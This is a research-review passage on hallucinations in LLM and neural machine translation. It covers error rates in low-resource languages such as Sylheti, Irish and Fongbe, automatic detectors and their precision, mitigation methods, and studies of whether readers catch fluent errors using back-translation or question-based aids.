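Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025), in *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting*, tested five LLMs on translation between standard Bangla and Sylheti, which has about 11 million speakers and which they treat as a dialect of Bangla. Human annotators reviewed 200 sentences in each direction and typically marked hallucinations in 15% to 17% of the translations. The rate was 12.6% to 13.8% when the instructions included Sylheti grammar rules and vocabulary.

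These figures are not comparable with the 1 in 3,000 for widely used languages, because Prama and colleagues counted any translation with "hallucinated or semantically inconsistent content", which could include ordinary mistranslations. A loose definition can produce a high rate even in a well-resourced language, such as the 11% that Vasileva and Sim reported for Italian. Many of the errors in the published Sylheti examples are standard Bangla words used in place of Sylheti ones. Such a translation may sound wrong to a Sylheti speaker, but it doesn't necessarily contain invented information.

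The sample was also small, at 200 sentences, so a rate of 15% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way. As in the other studies, the models did better when translating into the language with more available text. One simple word-overlap score was on average 67% higher for translations into Bangla than for translations into Sylheti.

In *Synthetic Fluency*, Castilho, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2025) counted the nouns and verbs that GPT-4 and its smaller Mini version invented when translating into Irish. Across three texts, GPT-4 invented 21 words, or 0.86 per 1,000 tokens, and Mini invented 52, or 2.14 per 1,000. To translate "sequenced", for instance, GPT-4 added a correct verb ending to the Irish noun for a series, producing a verb that does not exist in Irish.

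Most of these inventions would be ordinary errors by the definition used elsewhere, since the model was trying to translate a word in the source. They can still leave a reader with a medical term that is in no dictionary. Castilho and colleagues chose two science articles and a technical talk because a pilot test on general news had produced no invented words. The rates therefore apply to difficult terminology, not to Irish in general. At the time, ChatGPT switched users to the less accurate Mini version once they had sent more than 50 messages in three hours, which could have happened partway through translating a long document.

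Other studies don't report a hallucination rate. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* compared small models for Swahili, Igbo and Bambara by measuring how similar their output was to correct translations. It presents the results as curves and doesn't give the percentage of sentences that were hallucinated. None of these studies covers an Indigenous language of the Americas or Australia.

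Filling such gaps with a figure from another low-resource language would be risky. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra, 2026) compared two West African languages. Hausa has about 58 million speakers and Fongbe 2.3 million, but the study used similar numbers of English sentence pairs for them, 992,000 and 915,000. Both languages would be low-resource under Alastruey and colleagues' cut-offs.

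Three raters per language scored translations of 50 English sentences on a scale of 1 to 5. The LLMs averaged 3.4 to 4.5 in Hausa and 1.0 to 2.2 in Fongbe. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.03 in Fongbe, so almost every rating was the lowest possible. The raters judged overall quality, so the study doesn't show how much of the bad Fongbe output was hallucinated.

The number of sentence pairs was misleading partly because many of the Fongbe pairs were poor. Adjovi and colleagues examined 50 of them and found corrupted characters and an English sentence paired with romanized Chinese. About a third of the sample was religious text. An automatic score that relies on these pairs is also unreliable, but the human ratings leave little doubt that the translations were bad.

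The best model also depended on the language. Gemini 2.5 Flash came first in Fongbe and last in Hausa. GPT-4o Mini had the highest rating in Hausa, at 4.46, but scored 1.05 in Fongbe. A clinic that tested only Hausa might reasonably have chosen it for all its West African patients, including those who speak Fongbe.

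## Can software detect or prevent it?

Software can find most translations that are completely unrelated to the source, at least in widely used languages. It is much worse at finding a single plausible invention in an otherwise accurate translation. Hallucinations are also so rare in widely used languages that most of a sensitive detector's alarms would be false. Several prevention methods have removed most severe hallucinations in experiments, but a hospital or court usually can't apply them itself because they require access to the model.

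### Signals from inside the model

The cheapest detector uses the probabilities that a model calculates anyway as it writes. It averages their logarithms to give a score that researchers call the sequence log-probability:

score = (1/m) × Σ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x), for t = 1 to m

For "I have a fever", with token probabilities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9, the score is about −0.30. If "fever" had a probability of only 0.01, the score would be about −1.42. The detector flags translations that score below a cut-off, on the theory that a model assigns lower probabilities to its output when it hallucinates.

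Guerreiro, Voita and Martins compared ten detection methods on their German-to-English data. Sequence log-probability did best among the methods that need no human reference translation, and it roughly matched COMET, which uses one. Some methods designed specifically to detect hallucinations did worse. A counter for repeated phrases produced no false alarms, but it found only 32 of the 86 oscillatory hallucinations. Another method flagged identical translations of different sentences, but 37 of the 47 translations it flagged were not hallucinations.

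Confidence scores can be misleadingly low or high. In an example Dale and colleagues give from the HalOmi data, a system correctly left "Kemet." unchanged in Spanish, but the translation scored a suspicious −2.76, probably because the text is short and the word is rare. A sentence about a former Speaker of the House scored a confident −0.39, although annotators had marked the added "de Representantes" ("of Representatives") as hallucinated. That high score was arguably right, because a reader who knows American politics would already understand "House" that way.

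A second internal signal is how much the source contributed to the output. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) measured this with ALTI+, the tracing method described earlier, and averaged it over all the tokens in a translation. This worked well for fully detached hallucinations, but averaging hides small ones. Suppose the source contributes 60% to each of 16 faithful tokens and 20% to each of 4 invented ones. The average is 52%, which could easily pass as normal.

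Other methods use attention, the weights that a network gives to each source token as it writes. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins found that when a model put nearly all its attention on the marker that ends the source, the translation was almost always correct. Many researchers had believed that hallucinating models show this pattern.

*Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (2022) describes a more elaborate version, which measures how much a translation's attention pattern differs from those of good translations. This method was especially good at finding repetitive output in translations from Nepali. Dale and colleagues reproduced its good results on the German data, but found that it performed close to chance on the HalOmi data.

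All of these methods need access to the model's probabilities or internal activity. Someone who pastes text into a translation website normally gets only the translation, so the remaining methods are more relevant to most organizations.

### Comparing the translation with its source

LaBSE is a model that converts a sentence into a list of numbers. Its developers trained it to give a sentence and its translation similar lists, even when the two languages use different scripts. If a is the list for the source and b the list for the translation, the detector calculates:

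similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A value near 1 means the two sentences probably have the same meaning, and a low value suggests a hallucination. BLASER 2.0-QE also starts from such lists but is further trained to predict how similar two sentences are in meaning, on a scale from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (equivalent).

A third method, called XNLI after the data used to train it, estimates the probability that the source implies the translation and the probability that the translation implies the source, then multiplies the two. It should be particularly good at detecting additions, since "Take one tablet twice a day" does not imply "Take one tablet twice a day for seven days". But it treats omissions the same way, so it flags many of those as well.

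Quality estimation models predict how a person would rate a translation, without using a reference translation. They are common in the translation industry, but a general-purpose one, COMET-QE, was among the worst hallucination detectors in the German study. It missed nearly all the fully detached hallucinations, probably because its training data contained few terrible translations and it never learned to rank them.

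Detectors can be compared by their recall, which is the share of real hallucinations they flag, and their precision, which is the share of their flags that are correct. The table gives the precision Dale and colleagues found in 2022 when they set each detector to catch 90% of the hallucinations in the German data.

| Detector | Precision, all hallucinations | Precision, fully detached only |
|---|---|---|
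| Sequence log-probability | 13.9% | 31.0% |
| Source contribution (ALTI+) | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| COMET-QE | 14.2% | 6.0% |
| LaBSE | 25.9% | 70.3% |
| XNLI | 24.1% | 60.4% |

About 9.5% of these translations were hallucinations, so flagging every translation would have given a precision of 9.5%. Most of the figures in the middle column are not far above that. Even with LaBSE, the best detector, about three-quarters of the flagged translations were not hallucinations. The test was harder than ordinary use in one respect, because researchers had chosen translations that looked suspicious.

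Different detectors miss different hallucinations, so researchers have tried combining them. *Enhanced Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation through Simple Detector Aggregation* (Himmi, Staerman and colleagues, 2024) reports good results from merging several detectors into one. Dale and colleagues found that combining log-probability with source contribution helped locate individual hallucinated words in HalOmi.

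### Finding small additions

LaBSE is poorly suited to small additions, since a few extra words on the same subject hardly change a sentence's overall meaning. Vasileva and Sim found it inadequate for these and tried word alignment instead. Their detector, CheckAlign, works as follows:

1. Software matches each word of the translation with the source word or words it corresponds to.
2. The detector goes through the translation and looks for words without a match.
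3. If it finds at least two such words in a row, it flags the translation.

This method should leave "for seven days" unmatched in the clinic's tablet instruction. In 197 English-to-Italian translations, CheckAlign caught 17 of the 22 additions. The five it missed were each one word long, and flagging single unmatched words caused too many false alarms.

It already raised 59 false alarms, more than three for every correct flag. Many came from phrases that correspond to a single word in the other language. For example, the Italian for "kids get 56 pieces" used "avranno a disposizione" ("will have available") for "get", and the software failed to match the whole phrase.

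Vasileva and Sim also trained their company's quality estimation model further on artificial examples of added content. It raised no false alarms on the Italian set but caught only 4 of the 22 additions. It caught 80% of the larger inventions in the output from WMT's 2024 contest, while CheckAlign caught all of them.

Together, the two detectors caught 88% of the problems across all the test sets, with a precision of 77%. These figures probably overstate how well the detectors work in practice, because the researchers created nearly half of the problems artificially, by simply putting a phrase such as "Sure! Here is a possible translation" before the translation.

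Alignment would probably also miss some substitutions, because it shows that each word in the translation corresponds to something in the source, but not that the meaning is the same. When Gemini replaced "coveralls" with "masks" in the WHO's advice, for example, there was no leftover word for alignment to flag.

### Do detectors weaken in low-resource languages?

The most commonly cited evidence comes from HalOmi, which covers 18 translation directions. These pair English with Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian, Spanish and the lower-resource languages Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba, and also pair Spanish with Yoruba. All the translations came from a small version of NLLB-200, Meta's dedicated translation system.

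Dale and colleagues took pairs of translations with different severity labels and scored each detector by how often it ranked the worse one as worse. Guessing would score 0.5. The best score was 0.89 in high-resource directions and 0.79 in low-resource ones, so the share of wrongly ranked pairs rose from 11% to 21%.

In low-resource languages, performance generally dropped most for detectors that compare the source text with its translation, presumably because they had seen little text in these languages. XNLI's performance fell almost to chance. Sequence log-probability declined less, and BLASER, which covers many more languages than most detectors, was the best overall in the low-resource translation directions.

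LLMs can also act as detectors if a user gives them the source and the translation and asks whether the translation contains a hallucination. Benkirane, Gongas and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Translation Hallucination Detection for Low and High Resource Languages*, tested eight LLMs this way on 2,558 HalOmi translations in 16 directions. They used the remaining pair, German and English, to choose the instructions. Their measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient:

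MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of translations correctly labelled as hallucinated and not hallucinated, and FP and FN are the numbers of false alarms and misses. A perfect detector scores 1 and a random one scores about 0. The measure suits rare errors because a detector that approves every translation can't score high, even if it is right 94% of the time.

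In high-resource languages, Meta's Llama3-70B scored 0.63, well ahead of BLASER's 0.46. In low-resource languages, Claude Sonnet beat the other LLMs by 0.03 on average but performed only about as well as BLASER. For Yoruba into Spanish, BLASER and six of the other methods performed close to chance. These LLMs date from 2024, so newer ones may well do better. They were checking the output of a dedicated translation system, so the results don't establish how well LLMs detect hallucinations in one another's translations.

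*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) reports a more hopeful result from outside translation. LLMs answered factual and academic questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Their accuracy dropped sharply in the lower-resource languages, but the hallucination detectors' accuracy often dropped several times less. Detectors trained only on English examples did poorly in other languages, though adding training examples from the target language mostly fixed this.

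If the same is true of translation, detectors will need labelled examples in each language. HAT, a dataset by Chatterjee and colleagues, has 350,959 samples from 38 language pairs, or about 8,000 to 10,000 per pair, making it roughly 100 times the size of the German dataset. Professional translators marked the hallucinated words. The data is split into separate parts for training and testing detectors, and the test parts can be used to compare ordinary quality scores and LLM judges on the same material.

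### Disagreement between annotators

All of these scores treat human labels as correct. In October 2026, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao compared four LLMs with professional annotators in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* and found that the annotators often disagreed with one another too. Their study covers translation errors in general, not just hallucinations.

The most relevant error category in a test on English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations was "addition". The researchers compared the passages that two annotators had marked as additions, using F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.26 between two humans and 0.11 to 0.21 between an LLM and a human.

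If two professionals often mark different words as additions, a detector can't agree closely with both of them, which limits how accurate any detector can appear. The texts ran to several paragraphs, and professionals agreed more on major errors than on minor ones, so their low agreement score doesn't mean they would miss a blatant fabrication.

For overall quality scores, Almaghout and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha:

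α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Researchers often require an agreement score of at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions, and most results fell below that. Agreement was very low for English into Maasai, both among humans and between humans and LLMs. The best-performing LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with humans significantly more than humans agreed with each other in 8 of 44 combinations of language pair and subject area, and significantly less in 20.

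Human raters agreed closely on Egyptian Arabic (above 0.90), a clear exception to their disagreement elsewhere. About 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, instead of the Egyptian Arabic requested, and the raters consistently scored these zero, as instructed. The LLMs had the same instruction but scored them highly because the meaning was accurate. An organization that uses an LLM to check translations therefore needs a separate check for the wrong variety.

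The LLMs were also bad at reporting where an error was. At least 80% of the positions they gave did not match the words they quoted, so the researchers had to search for the quoted words instead. *SiniticMTError* (2026), a dataset of errors in Sinitic languages (the family that includes Mandarin and Hokkien), also reports that LLMs had limited precision in marking errors.

### Why most alarms would be false

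A detector's precision depends heavily on how common hallucinations are. Consider a better detector than most of those above, under these assumptions:

- It flags 95% of hallucinated translations.
- It wrongly flags 1% of all other translations.
- Hallucinations occur in 0.03% of translations, close to the rate found for LLMs in widely used languages.

If s is the share of hallucinations flagged, f is the share of other translations wrongly flagged and r is the hallucination rate, then:

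share of alarms that are true = s × r / (s × r + f × (1 − r))

Out of a million translations, 300 are hallucinations and the detector flags 285 of them. It also flags 9,997 of the other 999,700, so only 2.8% of the translations it flags are hallucinations. The next table shows the same detector at different hallucination rates.

| Hallucination rate | True alarms per million translations | False alarms per million | Share of alarms that are true |
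|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 285 | 9,997 | 2.8% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 50% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |

The bottom rows could describe a system working in a language it barely covers. Alarms would be much more trustworthy there if the detector worked equally well, but HalOmi suggests that it probably wouldn't. And when half of the output is invented, the sensible response is to stop using the system, which doesn't require checking each sentence with a detector.

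Whether a precision of 2.8% is acceptable depends on what happens to the flagged sentences. In the earlier example, a hospital translates 100,000 sentences a year, of which about 33 are hallucinated. The detector would flag around 1,030 sentences and catch about 31 of the 33. Having a translator check those 1,030 would be far cheaper than checking all 100,000. But if the software automatically withheld every 20-sentence letter that contained a flagged sentence, it would hold back about 18% of letters, or some 900 a year, and nearly all of them would contain no hallucination.

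The assumed 1% false alarm rate is also optimistic for small additions. On the Italian test set, CheckAlign wrongly flagged 34% of the translations that had no addition. A translator using it to look for invented details would have to check at least a third of the text.

A stricter detector can raise fewer false alarms. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (Tang, Chatterjee and Garg, 2025) used BLASER to score translations of about half a million English news sentences, and flagged only those that scored 2.5 or less out of 5. There were 47 flagged translations in German and 2,178 in Chinese. Native speakers confirmed severe errors in 87% of the German group and 97% of the Chinese group.

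So an alarm can be reliable even when hallucinations are extremely rare. But a strict detector probably misses many more of them, and Tang and colleagues did not measure how many. In a second sample of the same size, more than three-quarters of the flagged translations in both languages were repetitive, which made them among the easiest to notice without a detector.

### Trying again or switching systems

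Once a detector has flagged a translation, software can try to replace it. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins randomly switched off small parts of the network to get ten alternative translations, then used COMET-QE to choose the best one. On 200 translations flagged by sequence log-probability, this raised the share that were correct from 33% to 85% and cut the share that were hallucinations by two-thirds.

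This suggests that most of the hallucinations happened by chance, since the same model could usually translate the sentence properly. Fully detached hallucinations were the hardest to replace. COMET-QE was poor at detecting hallucinations but good at choosing among alternative translations, probably because most of the alternatives were reasonable.

Another option, proposed by Guerreiro and colleagues in 2023, is to switch to a different system. Tang and colleagues tested this with ALMA-7B-R, an LLM adapted for translation, using a larger version of NLLB-200 as the backup. Switching fixed 96.5% of ALMA's hallucinations on average. Generating 40 alternatives with ALMA itself and using LaBSE to select one fixed 99.6%.

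NLLB hallucinated in 1.74% of sentences across the five target languages, compared with 0.127% for ALMA. A backup system can evidently help even if it is weaker overall, as long as it fails on different sentences. The benefit was smallest for Chinese, where NLLB hallucinated most often and fixed 87% of the cases.

These results are more encouraging than those from HalloMTBench, where strong LLMs hallucinated on about a third of the sentences that had made other LLMs hallucinate, possibly because an LLM shares fewer weaknesses with a dedicated system than with another LLM. The studies also defined hallucination differently, and Tang and colleagues counted a case as fixed if its BLASER score improved enough, without having people check the replacements.

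Both remedies require a detector to check every translation, which adds cost and delay. An organization can switch to a backup system without access to either model, but this is of little use for languages such as Dinka, where none of the commercial systems tested was good enough to serve as a backup.

### Penalizing words that fit any source

Source-contrastive decoding tries to stop a hallucination while the model is writing. Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding*, start from the idea that an invented phrase is about equally probable whatever the source says. They therefore run the model on the real source x and on an unrelated sentence x′, and penalize tokens that are probable in both cases:

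adjusted score = p(token | x, h) − λ × p(token | x′, h)

As before, h is the text already written. The constant λ controls the strength of the penalty, and they set it to 0.7.

In the earlier example, the system has written "Do not" and must choose between "drive" and "listen". Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it assigns "drive" a probability of 0.50 and "listen" 0.30 when given the real source. It would normally choose "drive", which is wrong. Given an unrelated sentence about trains, it assigns "drive" 0.50 and "listen" 0.01. Subtracting 0.7 times these second probabilities from the first gives adjusted scores of 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15 for "drive" and 0.30 − 0.007 = 0.293 for "listen", so the system now chooses "listen", the correct word.

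Sennrich and colleagues tested the method on the small M2M-100 model in 57 directions, mostly low-resource. A score below 10 out of 100 on a version of chrF is a rough indicator of hallucination or output in the wrong language. The share of translations scoring that low fell from 7.3% to 2.4%.

The source contrast alone also increased the number of translations that came out in English by mistake, from 260 to 375 out of 57,684. Adding a second penalty, which compared the request for the right language with requests for likely wrong ones, cut that number to 88. With both penalties, the share of very poor translations fell to 1.2%.

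The method requires extra computation, since the model has to process each additional input, and it slightly lowers quality where the model was already good. In four high-resource directions, the average score fell from 61.3 to 60.7, possibly because ordinary words such as "the" are probable after almost any source, so the method penalizes some correct choices.

There is much less evidence for LLMs. Sennrich and colleagues tested only the language penalty on them, using Llama 2 models to translate from English into German and French. The penalty generally reduced output in the wrong language, but this doesn't show whether it reduces invented content. *Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Machine Translation Models* (Waldendorf, Haddow and Birch, 2024) also used M2M-100. Its contrastive method raised average COMET scores by up to 14.6 points on sentences where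 the small model had originally hallucinated.

### Training a model against its own hallucinations

Tang and colleagues wanted a model that would hallucinate less without a detector running beside it. They used preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse outputs:

1. ALMA translated 27 million English sentences, divided among Czech, German, Icelandic, Russian and Chinese.
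2. BLASER flagged about 16,800 of the translations as hallucinations.
3. ALMA generated alternatives, and LaBSE chose the best one for each sentence.
4. The researchers kept about 16,600 pairs in which BLASER approved the alternative, and trained ALMA to prefer it to the hallucination.

In simplified form, the training minimizes this quantity:

Loss = −log σ(β × log [π(good | x) / π(bad | x)]) − log π(good | x)

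Here π is the probability that the model gives to a whole translation, β is a constant and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The first term rewards the model for making the good translation more probable relative to the bad one, and the second rewards it for making the good translation probable in absolute terms.

Both terms were necessary. When the researchers used only the first, the number of Russian hallucinations in their half-million test sentences rose from 186 to 83,836, presumably because the model had learned to avoid the bad translations but not to write the good ones.

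With both terms, the average hallucination rate fell 96%, from 0.127% to 0.005%. The rate also fell from 0.273% to 0.030% for French, Italian and Spanish, which were not part of this training. Average COMET scores dropped by 1.0 point at first, but mixing in general examples of good and bad translations recovered 0.8 points without raising the hallucination rate.

The main weakness of this result is that BLASER was used both to select the training examples and to grade the finished model, so the model may have partly learned to score well on BLASER. A separate check for repeated phrases confirmed an improvement, but only for one type of hallucination.

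The reduction was also smaller for less extreme cases. With a looser cut-off, a BLASER score of 3, the share of flagged translations fell by about 75%, from 1.07% to 0.27%. Even this cut-off would probably miss an added "for seven days", so the study can't show whether such additions became rarer.

The method is expensive for the developer, who has to translate millions of sentences to find enough failures. It also requires a detector that works in the target language. It is therefore hardest to apply in low-resource languages, where hallucination is most common.

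### Better prompts and refusals

Users of an LLM can try to prevent hallucinations by adding information to the prompt, such as a dictionary, grammar notes or sample translations. In the Sylheti study by Prama and colleagues, adding grammar rules and vocabulary lowered the hallucination rate by only two or three percentage points, and part of that drop could be chance because the sample was small.

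Adding sample translations to the prompt does not reliably prevent hallucination either. Sennrich and colleagues found that one sample improved Llama 2's translations but did not stop it from answering in English. Samples can also introduce errors, as when Tower copied one instead of translating the new sentence. A dictionary seems safer than old patient letters, but somebody who knows the language has to compile it, and longer prompts cost more to run.

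The most drastic option is to refuse to use machine translation for languages that no system handles well. This prevents every hallucination in those languages, but it also loses the usable translations. Going by most raters' judgements, refusing to use Gemini to translate from Dinka into English would have withheld about one usable translation for every four unusable ones. That is probably worthwhile for medical instructions if an interpreter is available, but a harder choice if nobody is.

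The organization would have to enforce such a rule itself, because LLMs don't refuse consistently, as Claude's refusals in Dinka showed. It would also need to retest the refused languages regularly, since commercial systems can get better or worse within a year or two.

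## Can the people who rely on a translation notice it?

People who know only one of the two languages usually can't spot a fluent hallucination. Checking aids help, but people using them still made the wrong decision about a quarter of the time in the most successful experiment. Bilingual reviewers probably do much better, but they are slow, and they are hardest to find for the languages in which hallucination is most common.

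People normally have to compare a translation with its source to notice a fluent hallucination. When a clinic sends a letter in Haitian Creole, its staff can read the English but not the Creole, and the patient may be able to read only the Creole. Courts sending summonses and agencies sending benefit letters have the same problem. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) warns that unsupported information may be impossible to identify from the translation alone.

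### Do readers trust fluent errors more than clumsy ones?

In *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) ran a pilot experiment with 89 people in the United States. Each person read five machine-translated news passages in English and rated their trust in the system before and after seeing a human translation of each one. Only the fourth passage differed between groups. One group saw another good translation, one saw a clumsy translation that kept more of the meaning, and one saw a fairly fluent translation with the wrong meaning.

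The clumsy translation cut average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31. The misleading one lowered it by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change in the group that saw a good translation. This was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

However, each group saw only one example. The researchers also didn't check whether readers understood the human translation, so some may not have realised that the fluent translation had misled them. About half of those who read the clumsy translation misunderstood it, so they had good reason to trust the system less.

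In *Machine Translation Believability*, Martindale, Duh and Carpuat (2021) had 63 professional translators judge translations of 1,976 TED talk segments from Arabic, Farsi and Korean into English. Without seeing the original, the translators first rated how fluent each translation was and how likely its meaning was to match the original. They then saw the original and rated the translation's accuracy.

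Translators rated 93.1% of the fluent translations believable, compared with 10.1% of the disfluent ones. They still rated 22.2% of the inaccurate translations believable. These labels are relative, since a translation counted as "believable" when a translator scored it above their own average, so 22.2% is not the share of errors that would fool an ordinary reader.

The translators considered content as well as fluency. They did not believe "we need a human body. we should eat it", although it is grammatical. A doctor would probably be just as suspicious if a patient suddenly seemed to mention a prayer mat, but not if the translation invented a symptom.

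In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with LLM translations. They asked 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington to help a fictional Spanish speaker find a lost item. Visitors read her messages in Spanish and English, then chose which of two pictures showed the place she meant. In one message, she wrote that she had stepped on letters in many languages, which pointed to a decorated floor. The English version was "Write letters and signs of many languages", which pointed to a wall of sticky notes.

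Visitors who knew some Spanish noticed the clumsy errors but not the fluent ones. Those who knew no Spanish noticed neither kind, even though the clumsy errors were visible in the English. Both groups chose the wrong picture more often when the translation was misleading, but were no less confident.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who didn't know Spanish often relied on the translations because they couldn't assess them and had no alternative, not because they assumed the translations were correct. This complicates the claim that fluency creates trust. Visitors who saw misleading translations were also slightly less willing to use the system again than those who saw harmless inaccuracies (2.90 against 3.00 out of 5). But they had learned immediately that they had chosen the wrong picture, whereas a patient who stops taking tablets after a week may never learn that the translation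 was wrong.

*When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) hypothesizes that people judge an easy-to-read translation more favorably when the source is hard to process. If so, patients might prefer a simplified discharge letter even when it leaves out important details.

### What back-translation reveals and hides

Back-translation means translating the output into the original language again, so that the sender can compare two texts that they can read. Here are two constructed examples:

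| | Invented sentence | Wrong meaning |
|---|---|---|
| English source | Take one tablet twice a day after meals. | Call us if you have a fever after discharge. |
| Spanish output | Tome una tableta dos veces al día después de las comidas. Deje de tomarlas cuando se sienta mejor. | Llámenos si tiene fiebre después de la descarga. |
| Back-translation | Take one tablet twice a day after meals. Stop taking them when you feel better. | Call us if you have a fever after discharge. |

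A reader of the back-translation can easily spot the invented advice to stop taking the tablets, but not the fault in the fever instruction. The Spanish translation uses "descarga" for discharge from a hospital, which suggests an electric shock, a download or the unloading of a truck. The usual word is "alta". But "discharge" is a normal English translation of "descarga", so the sentence looks correct when it is translated back.

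*Round-Trip Translation* (Somers, 2005) reports that an older system turned "tit for tat" into meaningless Portuguese and then back into "tit for tat", so the back-translation hid the error. In another case, an acceptable Italian translation of an instruction to select a link came back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page". A sender who saw that would have rejected a usable translation.

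Newer systems can also hide an error in the source text by writing what such a text normally says. *INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026) tested this on farm machinery manuals in 24 languages, using 5,332 planted errors such as 300 hours instead of 30, or "should" instead of "must". A small LLM translated the altered passages into English, and software checked whether the errors were still visible.

The share of errors that showed up in the English fell from 81% to 65% after further training on the same manufacturer's manuals. For weakened obligations, it fell from 94% to 30%, because the model often restored the original "must". Standard translation quality scores rose at the same time, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the system had improved.

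A hospital could create the same problem by training a model on its approved letters and then using that model for back-translation. The model in this test had only 1.7 billion parameters, so a larger one might behave differently. But the cause is the same as in hallucination, where familiar phrases outweigh evidence from the source.

### Does back-translation help people decide?

Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021), in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, asked 52 English speakers to write requests for Czech and Estonian web forms, such as a note to a hotel, and let them reword their English until they were satisfied. Their confidence averaged 4.15 out of 5 when they had only back-translation, and 2.84 when they had only software that highlighted possibly doubtful words. Yet native speakers rated the resulting translations almost equally, at 4.24 and 4.13.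 Back-translation seems mainly to have reassured users, although the translations were already good enough to leave little room for improvement.

The evidence from medicine is more favorable. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) tested 65 physicians who knew no Chinese, using 28 sentences from emergency department discharge instructions and their Chinese translations from Google Translate. The physicians first decided without help whether they would give each translation to a patient. Then 35 saw back-translations, and the other 30 saw a quality label from software, such as "The meaning of the translation is consistent with the source."

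The researchers scored each physician by this formula:

score = (1/S) × Σ (± c/5)

S is the number of sentences, and c is the physician's confidence in a decision, from 1 to 5. The sign is positive for a right decision and negative for a wrong one, so a confident mistake lowers the score more than a hesitant one. The quality labels raised the average score from 11.2 to 19.6. Back-translation made no significant difference (7.9 before and 8.6 after).

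But physicians who saw back-translations were much better at rejecting dangerous translations. The table shows, for some of these translations, the share of physicians who made the right decision.

| Subject of the sentence | Clinical risk of the translation | With back-translation | With quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and medicines | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
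| Knee drained by surgeons | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drinking enough fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |

The software gave its best label to two of the nine translations with at least moderate risk. Even so, physicians said they would be more confident using the labels in their work (2.6 out of 5) than using back-translation (1.6).

Back-translation may have helped partly by making physicians warier in general, since those who used it did worse than the other group on accurate translations. The researchers had deliberately chosen difficult sentences, so 13 of the 28 translations were inadequate. If only one sentence in thousands contains a hallucination, the same wariness would mostly lead physicians to withhold good translations.

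### Checking by questions and answers

Comparing two long texts is tedious, and it is easy to miss a changed detail. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, had an LLM turn the comparison into specific questions:

1. An LLM lists facts from the source, and other software discards any that contradict it.
2. An LLM writes questions about the source, using those facts.
3. It answers each question from the source.
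4. It answers each question again from a back-translation of the output.
5. The user, or another program, compares the answers.

Software can also turn the comparison into a score:

score = (1/N) × Σ D(aᵢ, bᵢ), for i = 1 to N

N is the number of questions, aᵢ and bᵢ are the two answers to question i, and D measures their similarity.

For the tablet instruction, one question might be "How should you take the tablets?" The source would give the answer "twice a day after meals" and the translation "twice a day after meals for seven days", which would expose the added duration. A new sentence would be harder to catch, because the questions come from the source and might not cover it. In tests with planted errors, AskQE detected additions that changed a phrase's meaning but struggled to detect stronger adjectives and added details that the context already implied.

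The researchers then simulated, without users, decisions to accept or reject biomedical translations with naturally occurring errors. AskQE's decisions matched those based on professional annotations 75.75% of the time, compared with 68.85% for the best alternative method. But the scores overlapped heavily, averaging 0.736 for translations with the mildest errors and 0.688 for those with critical ones.

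A follow-up study, *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025), tested the method on 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish. Participants judged whether 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 information were safe to share with a neighbor, first alone and then with one of four aids. Half of the translations were safe.

| Aid | Correct decisions | Right decisions changed to wrong ones |
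|---|---|---|
| Table of questions and answers | 76.5% | 7.8% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| Explanation by an LLM | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| Highlighted errors | 64.7% | 10.0% |

Guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The difference between the question table and back-translation was not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether the extra step is worthwhile. Participants rated the LLM's explanations just as helpful as back-translation, but the explanations led them to abandon correct decisions nearly twice as often. Participants were also generally better at recognizing good translations than bad ones, although recognizing bad ones is more useful for preventing harm.

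This experiment used errors deliberately inserted using GPT-4o, and Mehandru and colleagues used errors from Google Translate. It is therefore uncertain how well these aids help people catch hallucinations that LLMs produce in ordinary use.

Back-translations also help only the sender, because a patient who doesn't read English can't check one. Physicians sometimes ask patients to repeat instructions in their own words, a technique called teach-back. A patient who answered "for seven days" would reveal the addition, but the physician would need an interpreter or another machine translation to understand the answer.

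### What human review can catch

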